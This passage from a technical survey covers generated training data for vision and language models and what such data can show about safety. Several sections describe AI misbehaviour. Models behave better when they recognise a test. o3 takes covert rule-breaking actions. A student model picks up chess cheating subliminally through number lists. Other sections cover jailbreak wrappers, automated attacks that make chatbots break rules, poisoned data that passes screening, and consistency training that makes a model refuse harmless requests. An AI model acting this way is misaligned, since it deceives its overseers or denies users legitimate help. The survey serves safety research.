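Each method also depends on a guess about what a misleading cue looks like. A classifier can get a picture wrong because the picture is blurred or mislabeled, and JTT will then give more weight to a bad example. If a pedestrian detector already relies on the pedestrian, MaskTune will cover the pedestrian.

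The skin lesions are an even harder case for methods that learn from mistakes, such as JTT. No malignant training picture has a bandage, so treating every bandage as proof of a benign lesion never causes a classifier to make a mistake on the training set. JTT would have no such mistakes to learn from, although a dermatologist could have told the engineers that a bandage does not make a lesion benign.

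## Generating training text from written rules for language models

If a user writes "I think the answer is B" next to a multiple-choice question, many language models become more likely to choose B, even if they choose A without the remark. Researchers call this sycophancy. The remark does not change the correct answer, so the partial specification is the invariance F(w(x)) = F(x), where x is the question and w adds the remark.

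Adding a remark to a question is far easier than adding snow to a picture. A program can insert the remark and leave every word of the question in place, whereas translating a picture can remove a pedestrian. The rule that the answer should stay the same still needs a precondition, because some remarks should change the answer. For example, a user who adds "I am allergic to penicillin" to a question about antibiotics is supplying a fact that the answer should take into account.

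### Consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) turned this rule into training data in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, each question without a suggested answer and saved its response, which often included step-by-step reasoning. A program then added a remark suggesting an answer, and they trained the model to give its saved response to the altered question. The saved responses served as labels, so nobody had to write any. The program picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested.

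They trained the model on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions, and tested it on new kinds of questions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed towards it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model was trained further on its own answers to plain questions.

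| Cue in the prompt | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training reduced the effect of the cue it used by 86% and the effects of the other eight cues by 37% on average. The second reduction is encouraging because nobody can list every misleading cue in advance. It depended heavily on variety in the training remarks. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases, and with a single version the reduction was only 20%. The effect of option order barely fell, perhaps because the prompt contains no extra text that a model could learn to ignore.

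These tests can't detect excessive invariance, because a model that ignored every cue and challenge would have scored perfectly. The cues always pointed to a wrong answer, and Chua and colleagues asked "Are you sure?" only after correct answers.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied the same method to newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided choosing it 67.8% of the time before training and 79.5% after. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%, but its accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion fell from 90.3% to 89.1%.

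It was important that the saved answers came from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for the earlier study, its accuracy on plain questions fell to 66.4%. Old data sets may also contain answers that follow an outdated policy. Fresh answers from the model avoid both problems, but they carry over any mistake it makes on the plain question, as FixMatch does with pictures.

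### Refusing too much

Irpan and colleagues also used the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The plain version is the harmful request, and the altered version puts it inside something like a role-playing game. They kept only requests that the model refused in the plain version but answered in the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

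They compared this with a method that works on activations, the numbers a network computes internally on the way to its answer. It minimises

E[‖h(w(x)) − h₀(x)‖²]

where h₀(x) are the original model's activations for the plain request and h(w(x)) are those of the model in training for the wrapped one. The average covers all layers, but only the words at the end that the two prompts share. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were as follows:

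| Training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matching answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Matching answers stopped almost all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. These requests are meant to look harmful, so the rate for ordinary users would be much lower. The extra refusals could arise because every saved answer in the training set was a refusal, so a model could fit all the examples either by ignoring the wrapper or by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak. Adding wrapped harmless requests with helpful answers would rule out the second option, much as shifting the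 stars and moons would have stopped a network from relying on position. Irpan and colleagues expect such a mixture to solve the problem but did not test it.

Consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe. If the model already answers a harmful request when asked plainly, the method teaches it to answer disguised versions too. Engineers therefore need another source of good answers.

### From a behaviour document to examples

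The written rules often come from a behaviour document, which describes how a language model should behave. Developers call this document a model spec or constitution. Most of its rules are partial specifications. For example, "Do not generate erotica" applies to every answer but doesn't specify what to write instead.

Engineers give the model a document of written rules and a user's request, save its answer, and then train it to produce that answer when given the request alone. This is close to consistency training, in which the model also writes its answer under a prompt that brings out good behaviour and then learns to give that answer under a different prompt. If this works, developers don't have to include a long document in every conversation.

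Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, was an early method for generating training text from written rules. A model answered harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote its answers using a short list of principles. The rewritten answers became training examples. The model then used the same principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices guided further training through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, added reasoning about the rules. A model received a request with the relevant policy, wrote out how the policy applied, and answered. Engineers then removed the policy from the prompt and trained a model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it would learn to recall the policy when it was relevant.

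The documents have since become longer and less like lists. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic released in January for anyone to use freely, mostly explains why the company's model Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses the document in training and has Claude write training data from it, including conversations in which the constitution matters and rankings of possible answers.

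Explanations probably help a model with cases that no rule covers, but they are harder than rules to use as partial specifications. A program can at least try to check whether an answer contains erotica, but checking whether it gave the right weight to a user's autonomy is much harder, and two careful readers may disagree.

### SpecAlign

*Specalign*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), describes a method for automatically turning a document into examples. They took rules from OpenAI's model spec, labelled them by topic and purpose, and drew ten smaller specifications of 8 to 13 rules each. Because rules can conflict, for instance when one calls for detailed answers and another forbids medical advice, each specification ranks its rules, with the model's basic mission above style and prohibitions above encouragements.

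Several language models then search for violations. One plans how to get a chatbot to break a rule, starting from a situation such as a teacher asking for a story for second-graders. An attacker writes the request, a defender answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer breaks the specification. If it doesn't, the attacker tries again, up to five times. When the judge finds a violation, the program saves the answer as a bad example and gives the same request, along with the rules, to the model that will be trained. This produces a request x, a compliant answer y⁺ and a violating answer y⁻.

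A successful attempt cost about four cents, nearly two thirds of which was spent on judging. The program keeps past successes that differ enough from each other and uses them as inspiration for new plans. The attacker and defender swap roles after each success so that neither settles into one style.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

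Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.1. With that value, the loss drops to about 0.31 if the log probability of the compliant answer rises by 5 and that of the violating answer falls by 5. The loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the log probability of the violating answer falls further.

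A good answer paired with a bad one shows where a rule's boundary lies more clearly than good answers alone, particularly if the two differ in little else. Wang and colleagues chose a model from the GLM family over GPT-5.2 as their defender, partly because GPT-5.2 broke the rules too rarely to supply enough bad answers.

They made 5,700 pairs for the ten specifications and trained a separate model for each. A language model then scored how well the answers to a separate set of prompts followed the rules, on a scale from 0 to 1:

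| Model | Average score before | Average score after | Gains for single specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.02 to 0.23 |

All 30 scores went up, which is good evidence that the method works for small models. (The gains of up to 26.9% are relative, although *SpecAlign* calls them absolute. The largest, from 0.52 to 0.66, is an absolute gain of 0.14.) The method also beat four alternatives on Llama. Two trained on SpecAlign's own pairs with a different algorithm, and the other two built their data by having models debate or compete with earlier versions of themselves. Removing any one of the team of models, the store of past successes or the role swapping lowered the score.

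Wang and colleagues do not list the most obvious baseline, the untrained model with the 8 to 13 rules in its prompt. They obtain the compliant answers this way, so the baseline should work fairly well, and comparing against it would show how much the training adds.

Writing style may also be a spurious cue in the pairs. The model in training writes the compliant answer and the defender writes the violating one, so the model can reduce its loss by preferring its own style to the defender's. The higher compliance scores suggest that it learned more than a preference for style. Engineers could check this by having the same model write both answers.

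The grounding problem also arises here. Nobody has defined "warm and gentle in tone" for a computer, so in the training set the phrase means whatever the judge accepts. Wang and colleagues had two doctoral students and GPT-5.2 check a sample of the pairs, and the three agreed 95.6% of the time, which shows that they applied the rules in much the same way. But agreement includes pairs that all three rejected, and the paper does not report how many pairs they judged correct.

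Tests for side effects gave mostly reassuring results, but the tests were small. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/59, so each test probably had 59 questions. On one test, the share of unsafe answers fell from 59% to an average of 52% over the ten versions of Llama, a difference of about four questions. The models handled harmless requests better than in the jailbreak experiment. On a test of requests that only look harmful, all three models scored higher after training, whichever specification was used.

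Wang and colleagues acknowledge that small sets of rules only approximate a full document. A real assistant has to follow the whole document at once, and a model that follows ten rules may still go wrong when an eleventh conflicts with them.

### Rare high-stakes decisions

One of SpecAlign's seed situations has a healthcare system choose between a high-paying private client and a community clinic. The main argument for generating such scenarios is that few real users will ever put a chatbot in that position. Most training conversations are about homework, code and emails. The decisions that worry safety researchers most include whether to accept being shut down and whether to use an unexpected chance to gain power. As with a person lying in the road for a self-driving car, ordinary data contain almost no examples of these decisions, and waiting for real ones would be dangerous.

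A generator can write thousands of scenarios. Engineers can vary the decision in each one, so that the model does not have to extrapolate from emails to running a power station. They can also vary details that should make no difference, such as the company's name, the length of the conversation or the tools available. These scenarios would have to make up only a small share of the training.

Training a language model on the right decisions for scenarios can help it reach them more readily, even if it can already write them, because it may otherwise need the behaviour document and plenty of time to reason. The generator's judgement still limits the quality of the decisions. Generated dilemmas also tend to state the relevant facts plainly and have one clearly ethical answer.

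That neatness can become a spurious cue. If every high-stakes scenario in training reads like a staged test, the rule "behave well when the situation looks staged" fits the data as well as "behave well". Testing on new scenarios from the same generator can't show which rule the model learned, because those scenarios look staged too. A model that learned the wrong rule would pass these tests and might still misbehave in a real emergency.

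Developers' own reports show that this concern is realistic. In its 2025 system card (testing report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the model recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. Anthropic then tried to reduce this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, apparently without success. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to train o3 against covert rule-breaking. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes it is not being tested.

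These reports don't prove that generated scenarios cause models to recognise tests. Models also read about AI tests in their ordinary training text, and a more capable model may be better at spotting an implausible story. Some models also mistake real situations for tests. If a model always mistook a real crisis for a test, the training might still produce good behaviour, though nobody should rely on that.

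Consistency training is a possible remedy. Engineers could treat the signs of a test as an irrelevant cue, take the model's good answers from scenarios that look like tests, and train it to give the same answers in scenarios that look real. This requires convincing scenarios, which generators have trouble producing. Logs of real work, with only the critical decision added, would probably be more convincing than stories written from scratch.

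### Subliminal learning

Generated text can also teach a model something that isn't in any of the rules. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A program discarded any output that contained anything except numbers. They then trained a student model on the lists. The student started as a copy of the same base model and never saw the instruction, but it often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

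The effect can be very large, but it varies with the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested a version with cats, training students on 25,800 number lists. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all its parameters, and 87% of the time with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA is a common method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, the smallest correction has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The 87% is a best case because Feng and colleagues report the result at the training speed that produced the strongest preference.

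Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. In their experiments, the effect peaked at a medium size of correction and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using one learning rate for every size, which was too low for the smallest corrections. They also found that training all the parameters transmits the preference strongly if the student sees 500,000 lists. For the larger corrections, repeating 10,000 lists forty times did not produce the same result. So the effect does not depend on LoRA, and collecting more generated data makes it stronger.

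Nief and colleagues found a reason testers might miss a preference that a student model picked up from its teacher. They trained students on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with a standard opening instruction in the prompt. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same instruction, but in only 12.9% when the test left it out. Untrained models named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. Feng and colleagues add that some students don't name their animal when asked directly but still mention it when asked for a short story.

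The usual explanation involves the models' common starting point. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) set it out in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the base model and θ₀ + εΔ those of the teacher, where Δ is a direction of length 1. If training moves the student from θ₀ by a small step s, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖s‖² − 2ε(s · Δ)

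Suppose ε is 1 and the step has length 0.1. If the step points partly in the teacher's direction, so that s · Δ = 0.03, the squared distance to the teacher falls from 1 to 0.95. If it has no component in that direction, the distance rises slightly. Imitating the teacher's numbers can produce many steps that bring the student closer to the teacher as a whole, including its preference for owls. The argument only works if both models start from θ₀, because the same parameters have different functions in a model with a different base.

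This agrees with what Cloud and colleagues observed. As Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*, the preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between models with different bases when the teacher answers a broad range of requests instead of listing numbers. Feng and colleagues point out that such answers keep faint traces of the preference that people and language models can often find by reading the data. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary learning from subtle hints. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different models through numbers alone, which hints in the wording can't explain.

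Dubiński and colleagues found that a teacher model can also pass on traits more complicated than a preference for owls. They trained a teacher to count letters with 95.2% accuracy, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the student reached 44.1%, while a student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%, so the skill must have come from the teacher's training.

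Another teacher tended to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training. Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which contain more information than the text itself. A developer who buys or downloads a data set usually gets only the text. The difference is one of degree, since the letter-counting student also had only text.

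Anyone who gives a teacher model a behaviour document, saves its answers and trains a student copy on them is repeating the owl experiment on subliminal learning with a different instruction. The method may work partly because the document's values pass to the student subliminally as well as through the content of the answers. But any other habit that the document brings out in the teacher can pass to the student in the same way. Using a teacher with a different base model would reduce that risk, but Irpan and colleagues' experience with GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers shows that training on another model's answers can make a model worse.

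### The limits of screening

Developers usually screen generated text with word lists, human readers or another language model before training on it. This works for mistakes that are visible in a single example, such as an answer that breaks a rule. Screening can't detect a preference for owls in lists of three-digit numbers, because the preference isn't visible in any single list.

The same limit applies to more serious faults. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data does not reliably make the mixture safe and can worsen the effect of the poisoned data.

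Screening is still worth doing because it takes little effort and removes the obvious errors. But developers also have to test the trained model. Feng and colleagues' results suggest testing it again whenever the training method or the amount of data changes, since the same lists can be almost harmless in one set-up and strongly bias the model in another. It helps to include a control, as Hatami and colleagues did by training a second student on the output of an otherwise similar teacher without the preference. Any consistent difference between the students then had to come from the teachers. Developers can do this only if they know which trait to look for or can compare the two students' behaviour very broadly.

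### Which risks also apply to pictures

Some of these problems also occur in generated images. When a judge accepts an answer that breaks a rule, the answer is mislabeled, just as an image is when a generator erases a pedestrian from it. The difference in style between SpecAlign's compliant and violating answers may act as a spurious cue, like the faint traces in CycleGAN's images.

Cloud and colleagues also produced subliminal learning in a small network for handwritten digits, so it does not require language. It does seem to require a student that imitates the outputs of a closely related model. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely between a GAN that adds snow and a detector that finds pedestrians, which are different networks with different starting points. It is more likely when a detector learns from labels made by an earlier version of itself.

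Hatami and colleagues tested models that read both pictures and text. They trained a teacher to prefer pictures of pandas, then had it count coloured shapes and write numbers within a range set by the count. A student trained on those numbers chose the panda from six animals 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control student. This was the largest effect among the animals and models they tried, and most of their results for features of human faces were too small to distinguish from chance. Both students saw the same pictures of shapes, so the preference passed through the teacher's numbers, and checking the pictures would not have revealed it.

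Recognising a test matters only for a model that can then act differently. A pedestrian detector may do better on simulated snow than on real snow, but it can't recognise the simulation and choose to behave differently. It also has no general character that a few thousand odd examples could damage. Both risks arise when the model being trained is a language model or a driving system built on one. Using a language model to write the training data adds to these risks because it can easily produce more text than anyone can read.

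## What generated data can contribute to evidence of safety

A company that trains a pedestrian detector on generated images of snowy scenes might claim that the images improved the detector, and also that they show it satisfies the rule that snow must not change its output.

The claim that generated pictures improve a detector is fairly easy to support. Engineers train one detector with the pictures and one without, then test both on real snow, as several of the driving studies did with real bad weather. They don't have to prove that the generator is good, because the test scores already include the effects of its mistakes. But the result only compares the two detectors. One that misses 4% of pedestrians instead of 6% may still be far too dangerous to use.

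The claim about the rule needs a longer argument:

1. The rule is right. If a person could still see the pedestrian, snow should not change the answer.
2. The generator implements the rule. It adds snow without adding, removing or hiding anybody.
3. The generated pictures cover the snow that the car will meet.
4. The detector passes a test on those pictures.

If engineers are 95% sure of each premise, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

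A rule can sound right but be false, like the limit on pixel changes that Tramèr and colleagues tested on handwritten digits. Rules about snow also have exceptions, and people have to find them before generating any pictures.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the generator's labels are wrong, people would have to check about 3,000 of its pictures, chosen at random, and find no wrong labels. They would have to repeat this check after every change to the generator.

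Coverage is harder to establish, because nobody has a list of all the snow conditions a car will encounter. Even if ten factors, such as depth, wetness and time of day, described snow completely, five levels of each would give almost ten million combinations. A generator trained on data from Swedish winters may also never produce the wet snow that sticks to a camera lens in New Orleans.

A detector that makes no mistakes on 100,000 independent generated pictures probably has an error rate below 0.003% on that generator's output. This is weaker than showing that the detector follows the rule, which applies to every picture. The test also needs correct labels, because a detector can be consistently wrong.

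### Testing on the generator's own pictures

A safety argument becomes circular if the same generator supplies both the training and test pictures. Suppose a generator never produces pictures in which snow covers a pedestrian's legs. A detector trained on its pictures can learn to rely on visible legs, and it will still do well on more pictures from that generator. It may then miss real pedestrians whose legs are covered by snow.

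Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. If the generator erases some pedestrians but leaves faint traces of them, those pictures keep the label "yes". A detector that has learned to spot the traces is then scored as correct, while one that correctly reports an empty street is scored as wrong.

An experiment in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), by Wong and Kolter, shows how much the choice of test can matter. They trained a generator on pairs of small photographs, each consisting of an original and a copy with blur, fog, snow or another corruption. They then trained one classifier directly on the corrupted photographs and another on difficult pictures that a search found in the generator's output. The table shows their accuracy:

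| Test | Trained on corrupted photographs | Trained on the generator's difficult pictures |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs, familiar corruptions | 87.7% | 90.3% |
| New photographs, three unfamiliar corruptions | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| Hardest pictures a search found in the generator's output | 17.8% | 55.6% |

The classifier trained with the generator leads by 3 to 5 points on the tests that don't involve the generator, and by 38 points on the one that does. The last lead is larger partly because that test measures the worst case instead of the average. But Wong and Kolter expect a classifier to do best on the set of changes it trained against, so the 38-point lead is little evidence of how well the classifier handles corruptions outside that set.

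Using a different generator for the test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the one used for training. Two generators trained on the same snowy collection probably share many mistakes, such as omitting any kind of snow that the collection lacks.

### From generated pictures to real error rates

A simple inequality connects the two error rates. Let P be the distribution of generated pictures with the labels engineers give them, and Q the distribution of real pictures with their correct labels. For a detector h,

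R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + TV(P, Q)

R_P(h) and R_Q(h) are the error rates on generated and real pictures, and TV is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set A of labelled pictures. The inequality holds because the pictures that h gets wrong form one such set, so the probability of that set under Q can exceed its probability under P by at most this difference.

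Suppose 5% of real snow pictures have wet snow on the lens and the generator never makes such pictures. The distance is then at least 5%. Even if the detector makes no mistakes on generated pictures, the inequality allows a 5% error rate on real ones. It should allow this, because the detector might fail whenever there is snow on the lens.

The distance must account for labels as well as pictures. The swapped generator on Elm Street produces exactly the right mixture of snowy pictures, so the distance between the distributions of pictures alone is zero. But the generator labels the empty streets "yes" and the pictures of the woman "no", so the distance between the labelled distributions is 1, the largest possible value. A detector that scored perfectly on those generated pictures would get every real one wrong.

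*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of methods for unfamiliar conditions, notes that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. For example, if every generated picture contains a faint pattern that no real picture has, the distance is 1, the maximum, even if people can't see the pattern and the detector ignores it.

Engineers can find a lower limit on the distance by training a discriminator. If it correctly classifies 60% of new pictures from an equal mixture of real and generated ones, the distance is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. But the inequality needs an upper limit, and a discriminator can't establish one. If it does no better than guessing, the distributions may be close, or the discriminator may be too weak to find the difference.

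*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) points out that the inequality is also too pessimistic, because it assumes the detector's mistakes could form any set. A more refined version considers only sets on which two classifiers of a chosen type can disagree, which makes the distance smaller and easier to estimate. This version needs an extra term, the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type can achieve on both distributions. That term would be large for the swapped generator, since no classifier can satisfy both sets of labels. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring this term usually requires some labelled data from the conditions of use.

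Engineers who have labelled pictures of real snow can test the detector on them directly and calculate a limit on its error rate without assuming anything about a generator. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors on n independent pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 0.1% and n = 3,000. So if the detector makes no errors on 3,000 pictures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1%. With one error, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

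It does require the pictures to be independent and to come from the conditions in which the car will drive. 3,000 consecutive frames would not meet this requirement, because at 30 frames a second they cover only 100 seconds of video, perhaps of a single street. The engineers also must not have used the pictures to choose between versions of the detector.

A low overall error rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. If one picture in 500 shows a wheelchair user, 3,000 pictures contain about six. A system that gets all six right could still have an error rate of up to 39% for wheelchair users. Engineers would need 3,000 real pictures of wheelchair users in snow to establish the 0.1% limit for them, which is why generated pictures remain tempting.

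### Proofs about everything a generator can draw

A test uses some of the pictures that a generator can make, while a verification program tries to prove something about all of them. Wong and Kolter describe this set of pictures as

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

where x is the original, g the generator and z a short code that selects one version of the change. They want S(x) to contain a close match for each real altered version of x, and to make such versions likely when a program picks codes at random. They prove that their type of generator meets both conditions if its training succeeds. Neither condition stops S(x) from also containing pictures in which the object has disappeared.

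The certification procedure adds random noise to the code 10,000 times and counts the classifier's answers. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that moving the code anywhere within a certain radius won't change the majority answer. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With the strongest noise, 39.4% of the test photographs were certified at a radius of 3.9 and none at 10.2. Even a radius of 5 is too small to include snow, frost and fog, so the certificates at 3.9 mostly cover milder changes such as blur and image compression.

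In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) looked for a proof instead of relying on chance. They joined the generator and the classifier into one network that takes the code as input, then used a program to try to prove that no code within a distance δ changes the answer. The program encloses each curved function in the network between straight lines, which makes the calculation manageable. If the answer stays the same for everything between the lines, it also stays the same for the real network. Otherwise, the program checks whether the counterexample also occurs in the real network. If it doesn't, the program tightens the lines there and tries again.

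For each type of change, they started with 100 correctly classified pictures and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The table shows how many they could certify:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small photographs | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog, small photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Slanting, handwritten digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |

The distance δ is measured in standard deviations of the code, so even a δ of 0.5 covers only versions close to the average fog. The classifier may still be right about a picture without a certificate, because the program may have run out of time.

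These proofs can reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. Two digit classifiers had almost the same accuracy on slanted digits from the generator, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 Wu and colleagues could certify 37.0% of the pictures for one and 73.8% for the other. They acknowledge that a certificate is only as reliable as the generator, and suggest that people inspect each counterexample to find out whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

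Verification programs still handle only small or simplified problems of this kind. Mohseni and colleagues consider complete verification infeasible for images and video. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes one test in which a generator slants MNIST digits and another that uses a simplified object detector for pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. Eight of the competition's thirteen programs gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. Even the winner had one such failure, alongside 3,164 correct results, so the reliability of a certificate also depends on the verification software being free of bugs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

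Some researchers verify a whole control system by replacing the camera with a generator. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The researchers first had to shrink the images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale, and replace their GAN with a smaller network that imitated it, as *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains.

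In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied an automatic emergency brake. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using an existing GAN that generates greyscale images, they proved that the car stops in time from 6,536 cells and found at least one failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on graphics processors.

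The proof covers every picture that this GAN can generate within the chosen range of codes, but those pictures reproduce the scene poorly, scoring 0.449 for structural similarity to the reference frames, where 1 would mean identical. Akinwande and colleagues also built a generator for colour pictures whose codes stand for physical conditions such as lighting. It scored 0.823, but they have so far settled only 82% of the cells with it. The reference frames came from a driving simulator, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

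*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses another difficulty, which is that training a generator requires enough pictures of the relevant condition, such as snow. It describes the change in words and uses a vision-language model's representation of those words. Engineers then need no snowy pictures, but what counts as snow depends on the model they are trying to certify.

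### Changes that nobody specified

All of these certificates concern a change that somebody chose in advance. Paul Christiano's *Synthesizing training data*, a post on the AI alignment website Arbital, proposed a way to prepare for changes that nobody has described. Christiano considers a system that people train every morning to predict which action a person would recommend in each situation, and then leave to work without supervision. All of its training data come from earlier days, so on 30 November it may encounter something that could only occur that day, and nothing in its training determines how it will respond.

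A second network, the distinguisher, learns to tell training data from the data the system encounters in deployment. If the distinguisher is more than 99% sure that an observation comes from deployment, the system stops and warns the user. On its own, this rule would stop the system far too often. For example, any picture containing a calendar would trigger a warning, although the date rarely matters.

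Christiano therefore adds a synthesiser. It makes new observations, and its reward is the probability that the distinguisher assigns to their being deployment data. People label these observations, which then become training data for both the main system and the distinguisher. Because the distinguisher learns to recognise the synthesiser's output as training data, the synthesiser gets a high reward only if its output is realistic. This resembles a GAN, except that the synthesiser has to imitate data from a future day.

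For a car, the synthesiser would make pictures like those its camera will take the next day, and people would label them beforehand. Because a person would judge each snowy picture directly, nobody would have to state that adding snow leaves the label unchanged. The safety argument would then not need a correct rule or a generator that preserves labels, but it would still need the synthesiser's pictures to cover the real conditions.

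Christiano describes the scheme as "not very good" and offers it mainly as a sign that the problem is not impossible in principle. One obstacle is that some data are too hard for the synthesiser to imitate. In the post's example, the pope publishes a dated message every morning with a cryptographic signature that the synthesiser cannot forge. Another network, the censor, hides as little of each real observation as it can while leaving the distinguisher at least 1% unsure. Here it would hide the signature, so the synthesiser could produce similar messages with the signature hidden.

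Hiding individual pieces of data works poorly for more complicated changes, so Christiano considers letting the censor rewrite or summarise an observation in any way. People would compare two censored versions and choose the more useful one. He calls this part "completely outlandish given existing learning techniques". People also may not know whether the missing information was essential. If the synthesiser can't anticipate the next day's data, the censor may have to remove information the system needs for its task.

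The distinguisher must also be at least as good as the main system at detecting new data. Otherwise the main system could detect a difference and behave strangely without triggering a warning. As with any discriminator, the distinguisher's failure to find a difference doesn't limit how far apart the two distributions could be.

Christiano also suggests rewarding the synthesiser for plausible cases that the system gets wrong but could learn to get right. Such cases are hard to define, since the system makes some mistakes only because the task is too difficult. If the method worked, it would prepare the system for every problem that people and machines could imagine together.

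The distinguisher learns what deployment looks like from previous days, which limits the kinds of change it can help with. If a car has never driven in snow, the synthesiser gets no reward for generating it. The scheme is better suited to gradual changes, including those that interest Christiano most, in which AI systems alter the environment where they and their successors work.

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) train a monitor to estimate whether a classifier is likely to fail, rather than whether a picture is new. They add haze and blur to pictures of road signs at several strengths and measure the classifier's accuracy at each combination. Accuracy above 90% might mean "normal operation" and accuracy below 20% "emergency stop". The monitor learns to predict these levels from the picture alone, so on the road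 it doesn't need the sign's correct label.

They point out that the monitor doesn't have to identify the cause of the blur. It could therefore react to grease on the lens even if its designers had only thought of rain. But it only learns to detect visible damage to the picture, so a sharp photograph of a person lying in the road would not trigger an alarm.

### Generated data in a safety case

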